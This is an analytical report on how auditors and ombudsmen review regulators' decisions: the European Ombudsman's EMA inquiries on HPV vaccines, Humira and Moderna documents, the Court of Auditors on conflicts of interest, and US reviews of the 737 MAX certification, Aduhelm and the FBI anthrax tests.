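Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, met EMA staff, sent them written questions and let the complainants comment on the answers. She then obtained unredacted versions of all the internal reports from the review. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1475/2016/JAS* (2017) explains that the office is not a scientific body and has no mandate to examine the merits of a scientific evaluation. The office can check whether the EMA has safeguards to ensure that its examination of the evidence is complete and independent, and whether it applied them. O'Reilly concluded that the EMA had applied them, and found no maladministration.

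Checking an expert's independence is largely procedural, because an auditor can compare the expert's declared interests with the rules. It is harder to check whether a committee's evidence was complete. An auditor can confirm that the committee received a set of documents, but needs to know the science to say whether an important study was missing.

### What the internal reports settled

O'Reilly could answer some objections by reading the file. The complainants said the committee had discarded criticisms made by one of the members leading the assessment. They had misread a version of the reports that the EMA had released under its public access rules. The full reports showed that another committee member had made those comments and that the lead member had responded to them.

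They also objected that the EMA had blacked out its searches of the medical literature. The agency said it had deleted them by mistake, and the European Ombudsman confirmed that the committee's copy contained them. The outside vaccine experts had not received the searches, but they had a list of nearly all the publications found and could have asked for more.

Two experts' declarations of interest were missing from the EMA's public database. The agency said they had expired and supplied copies, which showed no relevant interests. The chair of the outside group had done research on other vaccines for some of the HPV vaccines' manufacturers, but EMA policy allowed him to take part. These findings showed that the agency had followed its policy, but did not address the complainants' objection that the policy was too lax.

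The complaint that the EMA had accepted the manufacturers' data at face value was more difficult. O'Reilly found detailed assessments of the companies' methods in the internal reports. The committee had also used the EMA's own database of adverse reactions, published studies, a Danish report, and submissions from doctors and patient groups. She concluded that the companies' data had been "rigorously examined".

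But Gøtzsche and colleagues had objected, more specifically, that they could find no sign in the leaked briefing that anyone had reanalysed or even checked the raw data. The EMA told O'Reilly that every committee member had access to everything the companies had submitted, but her decision does not record whether anyone had repeated the companies' calculations. The complainants also said that the EMA had let the manufacturers omit a quarter of the vaccine trials from their review, for unclear reasons. An auditor could have checked this claim, which bears directly on completeness, by comparing two lists of trials. The annex to the decision contains detailed answers to the objections, but none specifically to this one.

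### Consensus as evidence

The complainants' most serious charge was that the EMA had presented a divided committee as a united one. O'Reilly acknowledged that members had held different views at first. But all of them had endorsed the final conclusion, so she reasoned that each must have considered the early doubts resolved.

The EMA publishes a dissenting view only if a member still holds it at the end of the review. It told O'Reilly that publishing abandoned opinions could confuse the public. She found this generally reasonable but suggested that the agency explain more fully how its committees resolve disagreements. An outsider would learn more from why a sceptic changed their mind than from a unanimous final vote.

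The committee's unanimity is some evidence that its members agreed, because they had a legal right to dissent and the committee had decided other cases by majority. But it doesn't rule out the complainants' suspicion that one or two dominant people can sway a committee that aims for consensus. The European Ombudsman saw no evidence that anyone had put pressure on the outside experts. However, such pressure seldom leaves a trace in an assessment report, and the Ombudsman's decision mentions no interviews with the experts or committee members like those the GAO conducted over Plan B.

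O'Reilly also relied on the committee's unanimity when she considered whether it had enough data. She noted that members could have asked for more or voted against the conclusion, and that none did. An auditor who reasons this way could hardly ever find that a unanimous committee had missed something.

### Questions the Ombudsman left to scientists

When an objection depended on scientific judgement, O'Reilly established what the committee had known and discussed, and went no further.

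| Objection | What the Ombudsman established | What she would not judge |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer rejected suspected POTS diagnoses without seeing the patients or their medical records | The committee received a summary of every case, including the rejected ones, and the lead members agreed with the classification | Whether the committee was right to leave those cases out |
| The companies' search terms could miss undiagnosed cases | The committee knew which terms the companies had used, and no member objected | Whether the terms were suitable |
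| Comparing observed with expected numbers of cases was unreliable | The committee discussed the weaknesses of the method and tested a range of assumptions | Whether the comparison was sound |
| Most "placebos" in the trials contained an aluminium compound or were another vaccine | The manufacturers had pooled the results from different placebos, but the committee did not compare the vaccine and placebo groups, because the trials had too few cases | Whether the placebos were suitable |
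| The EMA should have called for more research | The committee considered new studies, consulted the outside experts and decided against them | Whether that decision was right |

The EMA's conclusion relied heavily on comparing the number of cases reported among vaccinated girls with the number expected in that age group regardless of vaccination. Because doctors do not report every case, the analysis included a scenario in which only 1 percent of cases had been reported, so each report represented 100 patients.

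Gøtzsche and colleagues went too far when they argued that if such a comparison cannot prove that a vaccine causes harm, it cannot show that the vaccine is safe either. Even a crude comparison can make a large effect unlikely. An epidemiologist would have to work out how large an effect it could have missed. The public could learn from the Ombudsman's inquiry that the committee had considered the comparison's weakness, but not whether it had dealt with it adequately.

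The inquiry did lead the EMA to review its confidentiality rules for experts. The agency had told the complainants that experts who disagreed with a decision could discuss their views in public, but its standard confidentiality form did not seem to include this. O'Reilly also suggested that the EMA publish a list of the documents it holds on each safety review. The EMA did not respond to this suggestion, so she repeated it in her decision.

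### Testing secrecy claims: the Humira reports

An auditor needs less scientific knowledge to test a claim of secrecy, because much of the work is comparing the censored text with the original. O'Reilly made this comparison for three clinical study reports on Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug sold by the American company AbbVie. Each report described a trial's methods and results in detail.

The EMA had decided in January 2013 to release the reports to someone who had requested them. AbbVie sued, arguing that the reports were entirely confidential. The two sides settled in 2014, before the court ruled on that argument, and the EMA released versions with redactions that AbbVie had proposed. According to Pharmafile's *EMA responds redaction concerns*, the agency described these redactions as "very limited".

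O'Reilly opened an inquiry on her own initiative and obtained the full reports, the redacted versions and the EMA's correspondence, including internal emails. The European Ombudsman's *Letter to the European Medicines Agency* (2014) examines the redactions almost word by word. In one sentence about how patients responded to the drug, the EMA had removed words on both sides of "greater". O'Reilly thought the remaining text could mislead readers.

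In its 2015 reply to the letter, *Your Own-Initiative Inquiry OI/3/2014/(BEH)FOR*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted on 19 questions that it should not have redacted the information. There were 75 questions in total according to the Ombudsman's final decision, and 76 according to BioWorld, so the EMA conceded about a quarter of them. Several questions sometimes concerned a single sentence and others covered whole passages, so the share of redactions that were wrong could differ.

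The European Medicines Agency said it had overlooked these errors because it had many documents to review and little time. That is only a partial explanation, because its emails show that staff had noticed a problem on at least three of the 19 questions before the release. They had described one redacted passage as standard practice in clinical trials, but the agency eventually accepted the redaction because it did not harm the reader's understanding. O'Reilly pointed out that this is not a legal ground for withholding information. She could not have discovered the agency's reason from the censored reports alone.

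For many of the other redactions, the EMA relied on AbbVie's statement that the information related to the drug's continuing development. It admitted that AbbVie had not shared the details of its development plans, so the EMA had accepted a claim of commercial harm that it could not check, even though the reports were at least five years old.

By the time European Ombudsman O'Reilly closed the inquiry in June 2016, the EMA had released most of the disputed text in response to later requests. Her *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR* questioned four remaining groups of redactions. One covered the lot numbers of the medicines used in the trials, although manufacturers print lot numbers on every box they sell. O'Reilly asked the EMA to reconsider all four groups if it received new requests, but made no finding of maladministration.

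Another group included a table of results for different kinds of patient. The published text said there were no clinically important differences between them, but O'Reilly thought the hidden figures supported a different conclusion for at least some. Nobody outside could check whether she had read the table correctly. Her reading of it came close to the kind of scientific judgement she declined to make about HPV vaccines the following year.

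### Upholding secrecy: the Moderna documents

A later inquiry by the Ombudsman had the opposite outcome. In January 2021 a member of the public asked the EMA for the parts of two COVID-19 vaccine applications that dealt with the vaccines' quality. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein into the body's cells. The agency refused, and the inquiry covered two of the documents, both from the American company Moderna.

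O'Reilly's staff inspected the documents and Moderna's comments on their possible release. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) refusal of public access*, the documents contained the identity, quantity and concentration of raw materials, but no data on whether the vaccine was safe or effective. The EMA had already published the trial data. Few companies knew how to make mRNA vaccines, so O'Reilly accepted that competitors could profit from the information in the documents.

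The EMA had planned to release part of one document, but changed its mind after hearing from Moderna. The inspectors read that part and found mainly tables with their contents removed. O'Reilly agreed with Moderna that a knowledgeable competitor could still learn something from it, such as how many steps a process had. In November 2021 she found no maladministration.

The requester had raised concerns about an ingredient used in storing the vaccine. He learned that an independent office had read the documents and what sort of information they held, neither of which he could have learned with any authority from the EMA's refusal alone. But he had to take the decision on trust, whereas in the Humira case researchers could eventually read most of the disputed passages and judge for themselves whether O'Reilly had been right to object.

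The two outcomes are consistent, because the European Ombudsman distinguishes between evidence about a medicine's effects and details of how it is made. Public health normally outweighs commercial interests when the information concerns safety or efficacy. For manufacturing details, the person asking must give concrete health reasons for release, which can be difficult without having seen the document.

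### Conflicts of interest at four agencies

The Court of Auditors examined how the EMA handled conflicts of interest among the people involved in its assessments. The European Parliament had asked the Court in 2011 to study the issue across EU agencies, after press reports of several alleged cases. The Court chose four agencies whose decisions affect health and safety: the EMA, the European Food Safety Agency (EFSA), the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

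The European Court of Auditors based *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012) on meetings with managers and staff, a questionnaire, and a review of declarations of interest, minutes and personnel files. No EU law set common standards for all agencies, so the auditors also used OECD guidelines. They looked at how each agency had applied its policies to particular people, including some whose cases were already public. They did not decide whether those people had a conflict of interest, because that would have required intensive investigation and "arbitrary judgements".

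The Court concluded that none of the four agencies managed conflicts of interest adequately, though the failings varied widely. EASA had no policy of its own for most of its work and did not regularly collect declarations. ECHA collected declarations from its staff but kept them in sealed envelopes and had not reviewed them. When the auditors opened some, they found that a senior official rented an apartment to a company with many applications before the agency. EFSA saw no conflict when two of its experts advised a private organisation on the concept they were reviewing for the agency.

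The EMA and EFSA had the most advanced policies, and the Court praised the EMA for linking each type of interest to a specific restriction. But the EMA sometimes misapplied its criteria. It gave two experts who had worked for drug companies the lowest risk rating, although its policy called for a higher rating that would have limited their role.

In another case, the Commission appointed an expert to one of the EMA's scientific committees before the agency had assessed his declaration of interests. The EMA then decided that his interests should have ruled him out, but it had no power to dismiss him. He continued to attend meetings, and the Commission reappointed him for three years. His updated declaration no longer mentioned those interests, which was inconsistent with his published CV.

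The EMA's rules also had gaps. An expert could lead the assessment of a medicine while receiving a grant from its manufacturer. The agency did not count a spouse's large shareholding when it decided how far an expert could take part. National authorities did much of the assessment work, but the EMA did not check how they handled their own staff's conflicts of interest.

### The EMA's reply

In its reply, printed with the audit, the EMA maintained that it managed conflicts adequately but acknowledged room for improvement. It noted that the OECD guidelines did not bind it and that it could not control national authorities. It had introduced stricter rules for experts in September 2011, just before the auditors finished their fieldwork, and tightened them again in April 2012. The new rules took account of household members' interests and of company grants. In the headline of its press release,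 the EMA wrote that the auditors had "recognised" its handling of conflicts, although their report had found that handling inadequate (European Medicines Agency, 2012).

The EMA's best argument was that the audit had ignored other protections. Two lead assessors normally examine a medicine, a committee reviews their work, and the agency publishes lasting disagreements, so one biased expert might have little effect on the outcome. The Court did not test this. Its report shows that the EMA's controls were weak, but not that a conflict of interest changed any decision. Committee review also gives less protection if several members have similar ties to industry, or if the others defer to the lead assessors.

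A related risk arises before a company applies for approval, when EMA experts advise it on developing the drug. Pink Sheet's *Major Inquiry Into EMA Pre-Submission Meetings And Bias Risk Concludes* reports that the Ombudsman recommended ways to avoid even the appearance that this advice influences later decisions. The EMA then made changes so that experts who give a company early advice on a drug do not later evaluate it. The House committees had similar concerns about the FDA's work with Biogen on Aduhelm, although that work went much further than advice.

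### Parliament's vote on the accounts

Neither the Ombudsman nor the Court can give the EMA orders, but the European Parliament can put pressure on it. Parliament votes every year on whether to approve how the Commission and each agency carried out their budgets, a decision known as discharge. If it is dissatisfied, it can postpone approval and ask for improvements.

In 2012 the European Parliament postponed approval of the EMA's accounts for 2010. The European Court of Auditors reported that Parliament did so partly because of unsatisfactory management of conflicts of interest, and that it also postponed approval of EFSA's accounts. The Court published its report that October, after the postponement, so the audit did not cause it. The report became part of the procedure for the 2011 accounts, and the European Parliament's *Special report 15/2012 (2011 discharge)* summarises it there.

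Discharge gives Parliament a regular opportunity to question the EMA about matters that have little to do with money. Postponing approval embarrasses the agency's management, but it does not cancel past spending or change any medicine's licence. The procedure is also much better suited to complaints about how the agency is run than to disputes about whether a particular drug works.

### Has an EU auditor judged the science of an approval?

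None of these inquiries examined the scientific merits of any EMA authorisation. The HPV case concerned the safety of vaccines already on the market, and even there the European Ombudsman treated the scientific findings as outside the office's mandate. The European Court of Auditors said it could not assess the validity of agencies' methods for judging industry-funded research.

O'Reilly had the unredacted assessment reports on the HPV vaccines and complete study reports on Humira, but she had neither a mandate to judge the science nor a scientific staff to do it. Access to more documents would not have solved either problem.

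### Recent work on the EMA

Ombudsman inquiries since 2025 have continued to focus on conduct and access. Teresa Anjinho, O'Reilly's successor, devoted her first own-initiative inquiry to "revolving doors", or agency staff moving to the private sector, according to the European Ombudsman's annual report for 2025. Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) says she published a report on 15 agencies on April 20, 2026.

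The Court of Auditors had already criticised all four agencies it examined in 2012 for having no criteria for deciding which new jobs were acceptable. The European Ombudsman inspected the EMA's code of conduct and its rules on the competing interests of management board members, apparently as part of Anjinho's inquiry. The agency was to check a draft of the inspection report for accuracy before publication, and the published version would contain no confidential information.

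Anjinho's office received nearly 3,500 complaints about EU bodies in 2025, 54 percent more than the year before, and opened 492 inquiries, according to The Good Lobby's *Record high complaints to the European Ombudsman* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries* page lists a case from spring 2026 about the EMA's refusal to give full public access to data on suspected adverse drug reactions. O'Reilly's reasoning on Humira and Moderna implies that data about a medicine's safety should be much harder to withhold than details of how it is made, except where release would reveal patients' identities.

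## Can an auditor tell whether the technical judgement was right?

The European Ombudsman would not judge the science of the HPV vaccine review, and the US health department's inspector general would not judge whether 24 accelerated approvals were scientifically appropriate. Some audit bodies, including the Ombudsman, have no mandate to look beyond procedure. Audit bodies also tend to employ many accountants, lawyers and policy analysts but few pharmacologists or flight-test engineers.

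Auditors who lack specialists end up deferring to the people they audit. An auditor who cannot follow a statistical dispute has to ask somebody to explain it, and the people who know the file best are usually the ones under audit. When the Ombudsman treated the EMA committee's unanimity as a sign that it had enough data, she was relying on the experts to vouch for their own work.

The argument applies better to the Ombudsman than to American auditors. Inspectors general can hire outside experts, and GAO can evaluate whether a federal programme works, so they held back on drug approvals at least partly by choice. Even an auditor with no scientific training can find signs in a file that a technical judgement may have been wrong.

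### What a non-specialist can find in the file

Departures from past practice, like those GAO found in the Plan B refusal, are easy to identify but are weak evidence of error, since the new approach may be better. A departure is more worrying if nobody at the agency can explain it, or if the agency took the opposite view of similar evidence shortly before.

An overruled reviewer is a stronger sign, but only sometimes. If the reviewers disagree with each other, as they did over Aduhelm, any decision will overrule somebody. The auditor learns more when the reviewers agree and a manager overrules them, and more still from the manager's written reasons. A manager who explains why the reviewers misread the trial may simply have won a scientific argument. In the Exondys 51 case, the manager's reasons included a fear that the manufacturer would run out of money. That may be a reason to want the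 drug approved, but it isn't evidence that the drug works, and an auditor can see this without understanding muscular dystrophy.

A simple calculation shows how easily an unplanned analysis can mislead. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, and the company counts a result as a success if chance alone would produce it only 5 percent of the time. The probability of at least one false success is:

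1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent

An auditor can compare the dates of the plan, the results and the new analysis. If the company changed its plan before anyone saw the results, there is little to worry about. If it changed the plan afterwards and the new result only just passes, the finding could easily be a fluke. But this check would not have settled the dispute over Aduhelm, where the main doubt was whether clearing plaques from the brain helps patients.

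A missing assessment is usually the most serious of these signs, because it means the regulator accepted a claim without the evidence that should support it. It still doesn't prove that the product is unsafe. Sometimes, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, the company had a technical reason for thinking the assessment unnecessary, and then the auditor needs somebody who can judge that reason.

### The Joint Authorities Technical Review

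In June 2019 the FAA convened a panel of specialists to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, led the panel. Its other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA's members had worked on the MAX's certification.

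The panel spent two weeks going through certification documents that Boeing held. It also questioned FAA and Boeing staff and used Boeing's engineering simulator. It could not get some information because of US export controls and the secrecy rules for foreign accident investigations. It also did not see the contents of any briefings that FAA staff may have received on MCAS, the software involved in both crashes.

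The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) agrees with the inspector general's later audit that the FAA and Boeing followed the rules for approving the MAX as a version of an older aircraft. But the panel also examined the engineering, and it reached several conclusions that a process audit could not have reached.

One concerned how MCAS used the horizontal stabiliser. Aircraft normally use it for trim, which lets the pilot hold a steady attitude without constantly pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS moved the stabiliser to change how the column felt to the pilot, a use the regulations had never accounted for. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood this use, they would probably have required an issue paper, the formal document in which the agency and a manufacturer work through an unusual question. That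 work would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

The panel also questioned a calculation. Boeing had classified a certain failure of MCAS as "hazardous", so its probability had to be no more than one in ten million. Boeing's safety assessment multiplied the chance of the system failing by one in a thousand, to reflect how rarely the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. The requirement then became:

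*P*(system failure) × 10^−3 ≤ 10^−7, so *P*(system failure) ≤ 10^−4

With the extra factor, the system could fail a thousand times as often and still pass. An accountant could have confirmed that the multiplication was right. The panel's specialists knew that the factor came from FAA guidance on testing how an aircraft handles. They thought it was meant to help choose which flight tests to run, and that using it in this calculation was not standard industry practice.

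Boeing's analysis of sensor failures had a subtler weakness. The company had considered the angle sensor on one side failing completely while the other gave false readings. It rated that combination catastrophic and treated it as the worst case, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a single faulty sensor dangerous, and one faulty sensor is much more likely than two.

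Boeing analysed how MCAS could fail under Revision C of the software's requirements, in which it worked only at high speed. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Anyone could have noticed this gap by comparing the revision letters. But Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore required no new assessment. An auditor could have recorded that explanation, but would have needed an engineer's help to judge whether it was right.

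The Joint Authorities Technical Review also challenged the standard the FAA had used to measure compliance. The assumption that airline pilots would respond within four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which allowed about one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. The panel found no studies to support those figures. In a related test of the MAX, Boeing showed that pilots could cope after the stabiliser had moved for three seconds at 0.2 degrees a second, a total of 0.6 degrees. MCAS could move it at 0.27 degrees a second, or 0.81 degrees in three seconds. A process audit does not test the rules themselves, so it would have passed an aircraft that met a badly chosen standard.

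The panel's boldest conclusion was its stated belief that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS "would likely have resulted in design changes that would have improved safety". Nobody can prove what the FAA would have done. The panel had no concerns, however, about the normal operation of MCAS at high speed, and it judged the certification for flight in icy conditions acceptable.

The panel found that some FAA engineers had limited experience of key parts of the programme, but also that Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across many documents and delivered it to separate groups. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) simplified this to a finding that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system.

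The arrangement's main weakness was that the FAA set it up. The agency defined the panel's task and made clear that the findings would not inform its decision on returning the MAX to service. The members worked with whatever information the FAA and Boeing gave them. None of them was a maintenance expert, so they could not assess whether the design was suitable from a maintenance point of view. The FAA appointed a second group of independent specialists to evaluate the redesigned software, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Both groups had the expertise that auditors usually lack, but they were not independent of the agency in the way an auditor is.

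### GAO's scientists

GAO has that independence, and it has been trying to add the expertise. In January 2019 it created a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 166 in 2024, and GAO planned to reach 175 in 2025. Its staff hold more than 100 advanced degrees, including 42 doctorates, in subjects such as microbiology, nuclear physics and aerospace engineering.

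GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)* describes a team that assesses new technologies for Congress, oversees federal science programmes and publishes guides to managing complex projects. The team also helps GAO's other auditors, and contributed to 212 reports in 2024. A council of 23 outside experts advises it three times a year, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, help it find specialists for particular studies. GAO needs this outside help because the team's 166 people cover everything from nuclear waste to gene editing, so it cannot have many specialists in any one subject.

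GAO as a whole has been shrinking. Acting Comptroller General Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told a Senate subcommittee that GAO's request would pay for 3,210 staff, 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024, but did not say how many would be scientists. FedScoop reported that more than 120 employees, including important IT staff, left in a first round of early retirement and voluntary departure offers.

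GAO's audit of the FBI's investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters is a good example of what GAO can do with technical evidence. The letters killed five people and sickened 17. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army researcher, had acted alone. Part of its case was that spores in the letters shared four mutations with spores in a flask in his laboratory.

GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) examined the genetic tests behind that match. It found that the FBI's four contractors had generally verified and validated their tests, but that the FBI had no common framework for doing so and one contractor had skipped verification testing. A non-specialist could perhaps have noticed the skipped step, but GAO's deeper criticism took some knowledge of biology to make. PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* quotes the auditors' statement that the significance of using such mutations as genetic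 markers "is not clear". If the same mutations can arise independently in different batches of spores, a match is weaker evidence that the spores came from the same flask.

GAO had asked a committee of the American Statistical Association to review the statistical side of its planned method and a draft of its report, according to Amstat News' *GAO to FBI*. GAO took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. The headline of CBS News' *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* was blunter than GAO had been, since GAO called the tests generally valid. Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed* reported that the FBI agreed to develop a framework for future cases but said it had "complete confidence" in its scientific results.

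GAO sometimes tests products too. For a 2023 audit that took less than nine months, it bought 12 prenatal supplements and had an accredited laboratory measure their nutrients. In 11 of them, at least one nutrient was above or below the level on the label. Testing works well when it is cheap and the label provides a clear standard, but GAO could not repeat a large drug trial or a year of flight tests in the same way.

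### Should auditors judge the merits at all?

Some objections to merits review concern responsibility. The FDA has to answer for patients harmed by a bad drug and for patients who die waiting for a good one, while an auditor doesn't have to answer for either. If the auditor's scientific opinions had much influence, it would become a second regulator, and companies and patient groups would lobby it as well as the FDA.

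The auditor's opinion would not bind the regulator, though, and it need not cover the whole decision. In the anthrax audit, GAO asked whether the tests could support the conclusions that the FBI drew from them, and did not assess whether Ivins was guilty. An auditor of a drug approval could ask whether a competent reviewer could reasonably have reached the decision on the evidence in the file. American courts already use a similarly deferential test when they review agencies' decisions. Such a test would leave close calls to the regulator, but would be hard to apply to a case like Aduhelm, where qualified people disagreed about what was reasonable.

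Hindsight is a harder problem, because the Joint Authorities Technical Review, like the Transportation Department's inspector general, already knew which system to examine. A flaw that looks obvious after a crash may not have stood out in 2014, when a designer had thousands of possible failures to think about.

Documents from before the crashes are a partial safeguard against hindsight, because they show that at least some of the problems were visible at the time. In its review of the MAX, the EU's aviation agency had recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of combined failures as part of the certification. One of Boeing's delegates had raised the single-sensor question in 2015. A better safeguard would be to review decisions, including some chosen at random, before anyone knows how they turned out. Auditors would then see ordinary decisions as well as disasters, and could learn how often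 a sound approval has an untidy file.

Merits review, like publication, could also make regulators' staff write more defensively. But a reviewer whose manager overrules them has good reason to want the objection on record, particularly if the product later fails. Both effects are hard to measure because an auditor can't count doubts that nobody wrote down. An auditor can reduce the risk of defensive writing by leaving individual reviewers' names out of its reports and by treating recorded doubts as a sign of a careful review.

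All of these objections have more force against routine second-guessing than against an occasional expert review of a decision with very high stakes.

### What process audits can do to an agency

Auditing only procedure also has drawbacks. In *The Audit Society* (1999), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), argued that political demands for accountability had led to more auditing, and that people expected more from audits than audits could deliver. He also argued that audits impose their own values on organisations, often with harmful results. According to LSE's summary of his research, organisations introduced quantitative measures of performance to become "auditable". Staff then have a reason to work on whatever an auditor can check, even if something else matters more.

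In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, the anthropologists Shore and Wright (2026) describe this happening in British universities. Schools, charities and universities had to create paper trails and minutes for external auditors, and Shore and Wright felt that the emphasis on what auditors measured was pulling them away from teaching and research.

The panel that reviewed the MAX found something similar in aviation. Some of the Boeing engineers it spoke to emphasised meeting each certification requirement without necessarily appreciating the safety reason for it. Boeing's hazard assessments seemed to the panel to document a settled design, when they should have helped engineers find new hazards and change it. An auditor who checked only that the assessments existed would have rewarded this approach.

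Critics wanted a better account of how these effects persist and change. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers them with a model from his earlier paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*. Power (2021) argued that keeping an audit trail shapes people's habits and disposes them to keep producing auditable records. But he also concluded that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may even strengthen them.

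The record on drugs and aircraft gives some support to that more favourable view. The FDA's failure to keep minutes of its meetings with Biogen made the Aduhelm approval harder to examine, and the missing analysis of MCAS was discovered because Boeing had numbered its revisions. Safety paperwork also differs from much of what Shore and Wright complain about, because an engineer has to think through how a system could fail to write a proper hazard assessment, whereas a lecturer can teach well without writing minutes.

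An auditor can guard against Power's problem by choosing a few assessments and asking a specialist to read them closely, instead of counting how many the agency has completed. The FAA far exceeded its required number of audits at Boeing and its suppliers, but still could not tell which manufacturing processes nobody had checked.

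## What happened after the reports, and how have audits been blocked?

Inspectors general made 16 recommendations in their main reports on accelerated approval and the certification of the 737 MAX. The FDA rejected one of them, and the FAA had not finished two others by mid-2026. All three closely addressed what had gone wrong. Congress also changed the law after both controversies, though more because of the crashes and its own committees' work than because of the auditors. Officials in Washington and Brussels withheld some of the evidence from people trying to examine it, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general.

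### What the FDA changed

In 2022 Congress required the FDA to set up a council of senior officials to keep its accelerated approval decisions consistent. The health department's inspector general recommended that the FDA define factors that would require it to seek the council's advice on an application. The FDA disagreed, and on May 18, 2026, the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented. The FDA can therefore keep deciding case by case which applications the council sees.

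On the same day, the inspector general's office closed its other recommendation, on records of meetings with companies, as implemented. Better records should help future auditors, but only if staff also record informal contacts like those between the FDA's working group and Biogen.

The FDA accepted more paperwork but refused a limit on its managers' discretion. The council might not have changed much, since even the commissioner backed the manager who overruled the reviewers on Exondys 51. But compulsory referral would at least have put the council's advice on record. Neither recommendation affected a drug that was already on sale.

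GAO's report on Plan B contained no recommendations, but a federal judge drew on its findings in 2009 when he ruled that political pressure had distorted the FDA's handling of the drug. The FDA had allowed over-the-counter sales to adults in 2006, and it removed the age limit in 2013 after the same judge ordered it to.

### What the FAA left unfinished

The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit of the MAX's certification. More than five years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General still listed two as open.

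One recommendation is for the FAA to update its Changed Product Rule to account for advances in technology. The rule determines how far a new version of an old aircraft must meet current standards. Boeing had added MCAS to a design from the 1960s. Changing a federal rule is slow because the FAA has to publish a proposal and consider comments, and it also tries to keep its rules consistent with those of other countries.

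The other open recommendation is harder to excuse, because it mainly requires new internal procedures. The inspector general wanted the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group to formally document its approvals and record how it conducts flight tests. The group oversees the boards that decide what pilots must learn about a new aircraft. FAA employees told the Senate Commerce Committee that the MAX's board had removed MCAS from consideration at the request of Boeing's chief technical pilot.

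In October 2015, 17 months before the FAA certified the MAX, the inspector general recommended that the agency develop tools for directing its oversight of delegated certification towards the greatest risks. The Senate Commerce Committee found this recommendation still unresolved in December 2020. An auditor had identified a central weakness in the system before either crash, and the FAA had not corrected it, though nobody can show that such tools would have led the FAA to MCAS.

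Even when an agency completes a recommendation, the problem behind it may remain. The Senate committee traced complaints about the training of FAA safety inspectors to 1989, when GAO reported that only 37 percent of active inspectors had received the required training in a six-month period. The FAA opened an office to oversee training. In 2005 GAO reported that only about half of the inspectors thought they had the technical knowledge to do their jobs effectively, and the FAA responded with two DVD courses and one online course.

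In 2019 the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, examined the records of 22 inspectors. It found that 16 had not completed required formal classes, and that three of those 16 had served on the MAX's pilot training board. The FAA maintained that everyone on the board had the training needed for their work.

### Did the audits lead to new laws?

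Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in response to the crashes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, and it became law on December 27, 2020. The Act requires the FAA to approve the company employees who make findings on its behalf, and forbids their managers from interfering with that work. It also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, can control an aircraft without a pilot's command.

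The inspector general's 14 recommendations cannot have caused this law, because they came out two months after it. His earlier timeline of the certification came out in June 2020, when Congress was already writing the legislation. Senators had released a revised bill about two weeks before, according to Roll Call's *FAA keeping Senate panel ‘in the dark’ about 737 Max approval*. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Peter DeFazio, who was preparing the House bill, said the timeline reinforced some of his committee's own findings. The timeline gave legislators support from a nonpartisan office, but they had already decided to act.

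Audits before the crashes had much less effect. Two years before the inspector general's 2015 warning, a GAO official told a House hearing that FAA staff had not kept pace with changes in the industry. Congress still passed a law in October 2018, weeks before the first crash, that encouraged the FAA to delegate more, and policy changed direction only after the crashes had killed 346 people.

The accelerated approval reforms of December 2022 had a similar history. They let the FDA require a company to start its confirmatory trial before approval, and gave the agency a faster way to withdraw a drug that fails to show a benefit. The House had already passed a version that June, a year after the Aduhelm approval. In September the health department's inspector general strengthened the case for the reforms by reporting that more than a third of the drugs with accelerated approval still had unfinished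 confirmatory trials.

The House committees published their report on Aduhelm on December 29, 2022, the day the President signed the reforms. Their investigation may have influenced members while it was under way, but the report came too late to do so. The inspector general's review of 24 drugs came out two years after that.

### An auditor who asked for publication

In November 2020 GAO used its access to the FDA to argue that the public should see more of the agency's scientific reviews. GAO was examining emergency use authorisations, which let doctors use unapproved products during a declared emergency if the evidence suggests that they may work and that their benefits outweigh their risks. The FDA had issued four for COVID-19 treatments. It routinely published its scientific reviews of newly approved drugs, but GAO's *COVID-19* (2020) found that it did not uniformly publish its reviews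 for these authorisations.

GAO recommended that the FDA find ways to publish the same kind of information for every emergency authorisation, and ask for new legal authority if it needed any. The health department neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it shared the goal of transparency.

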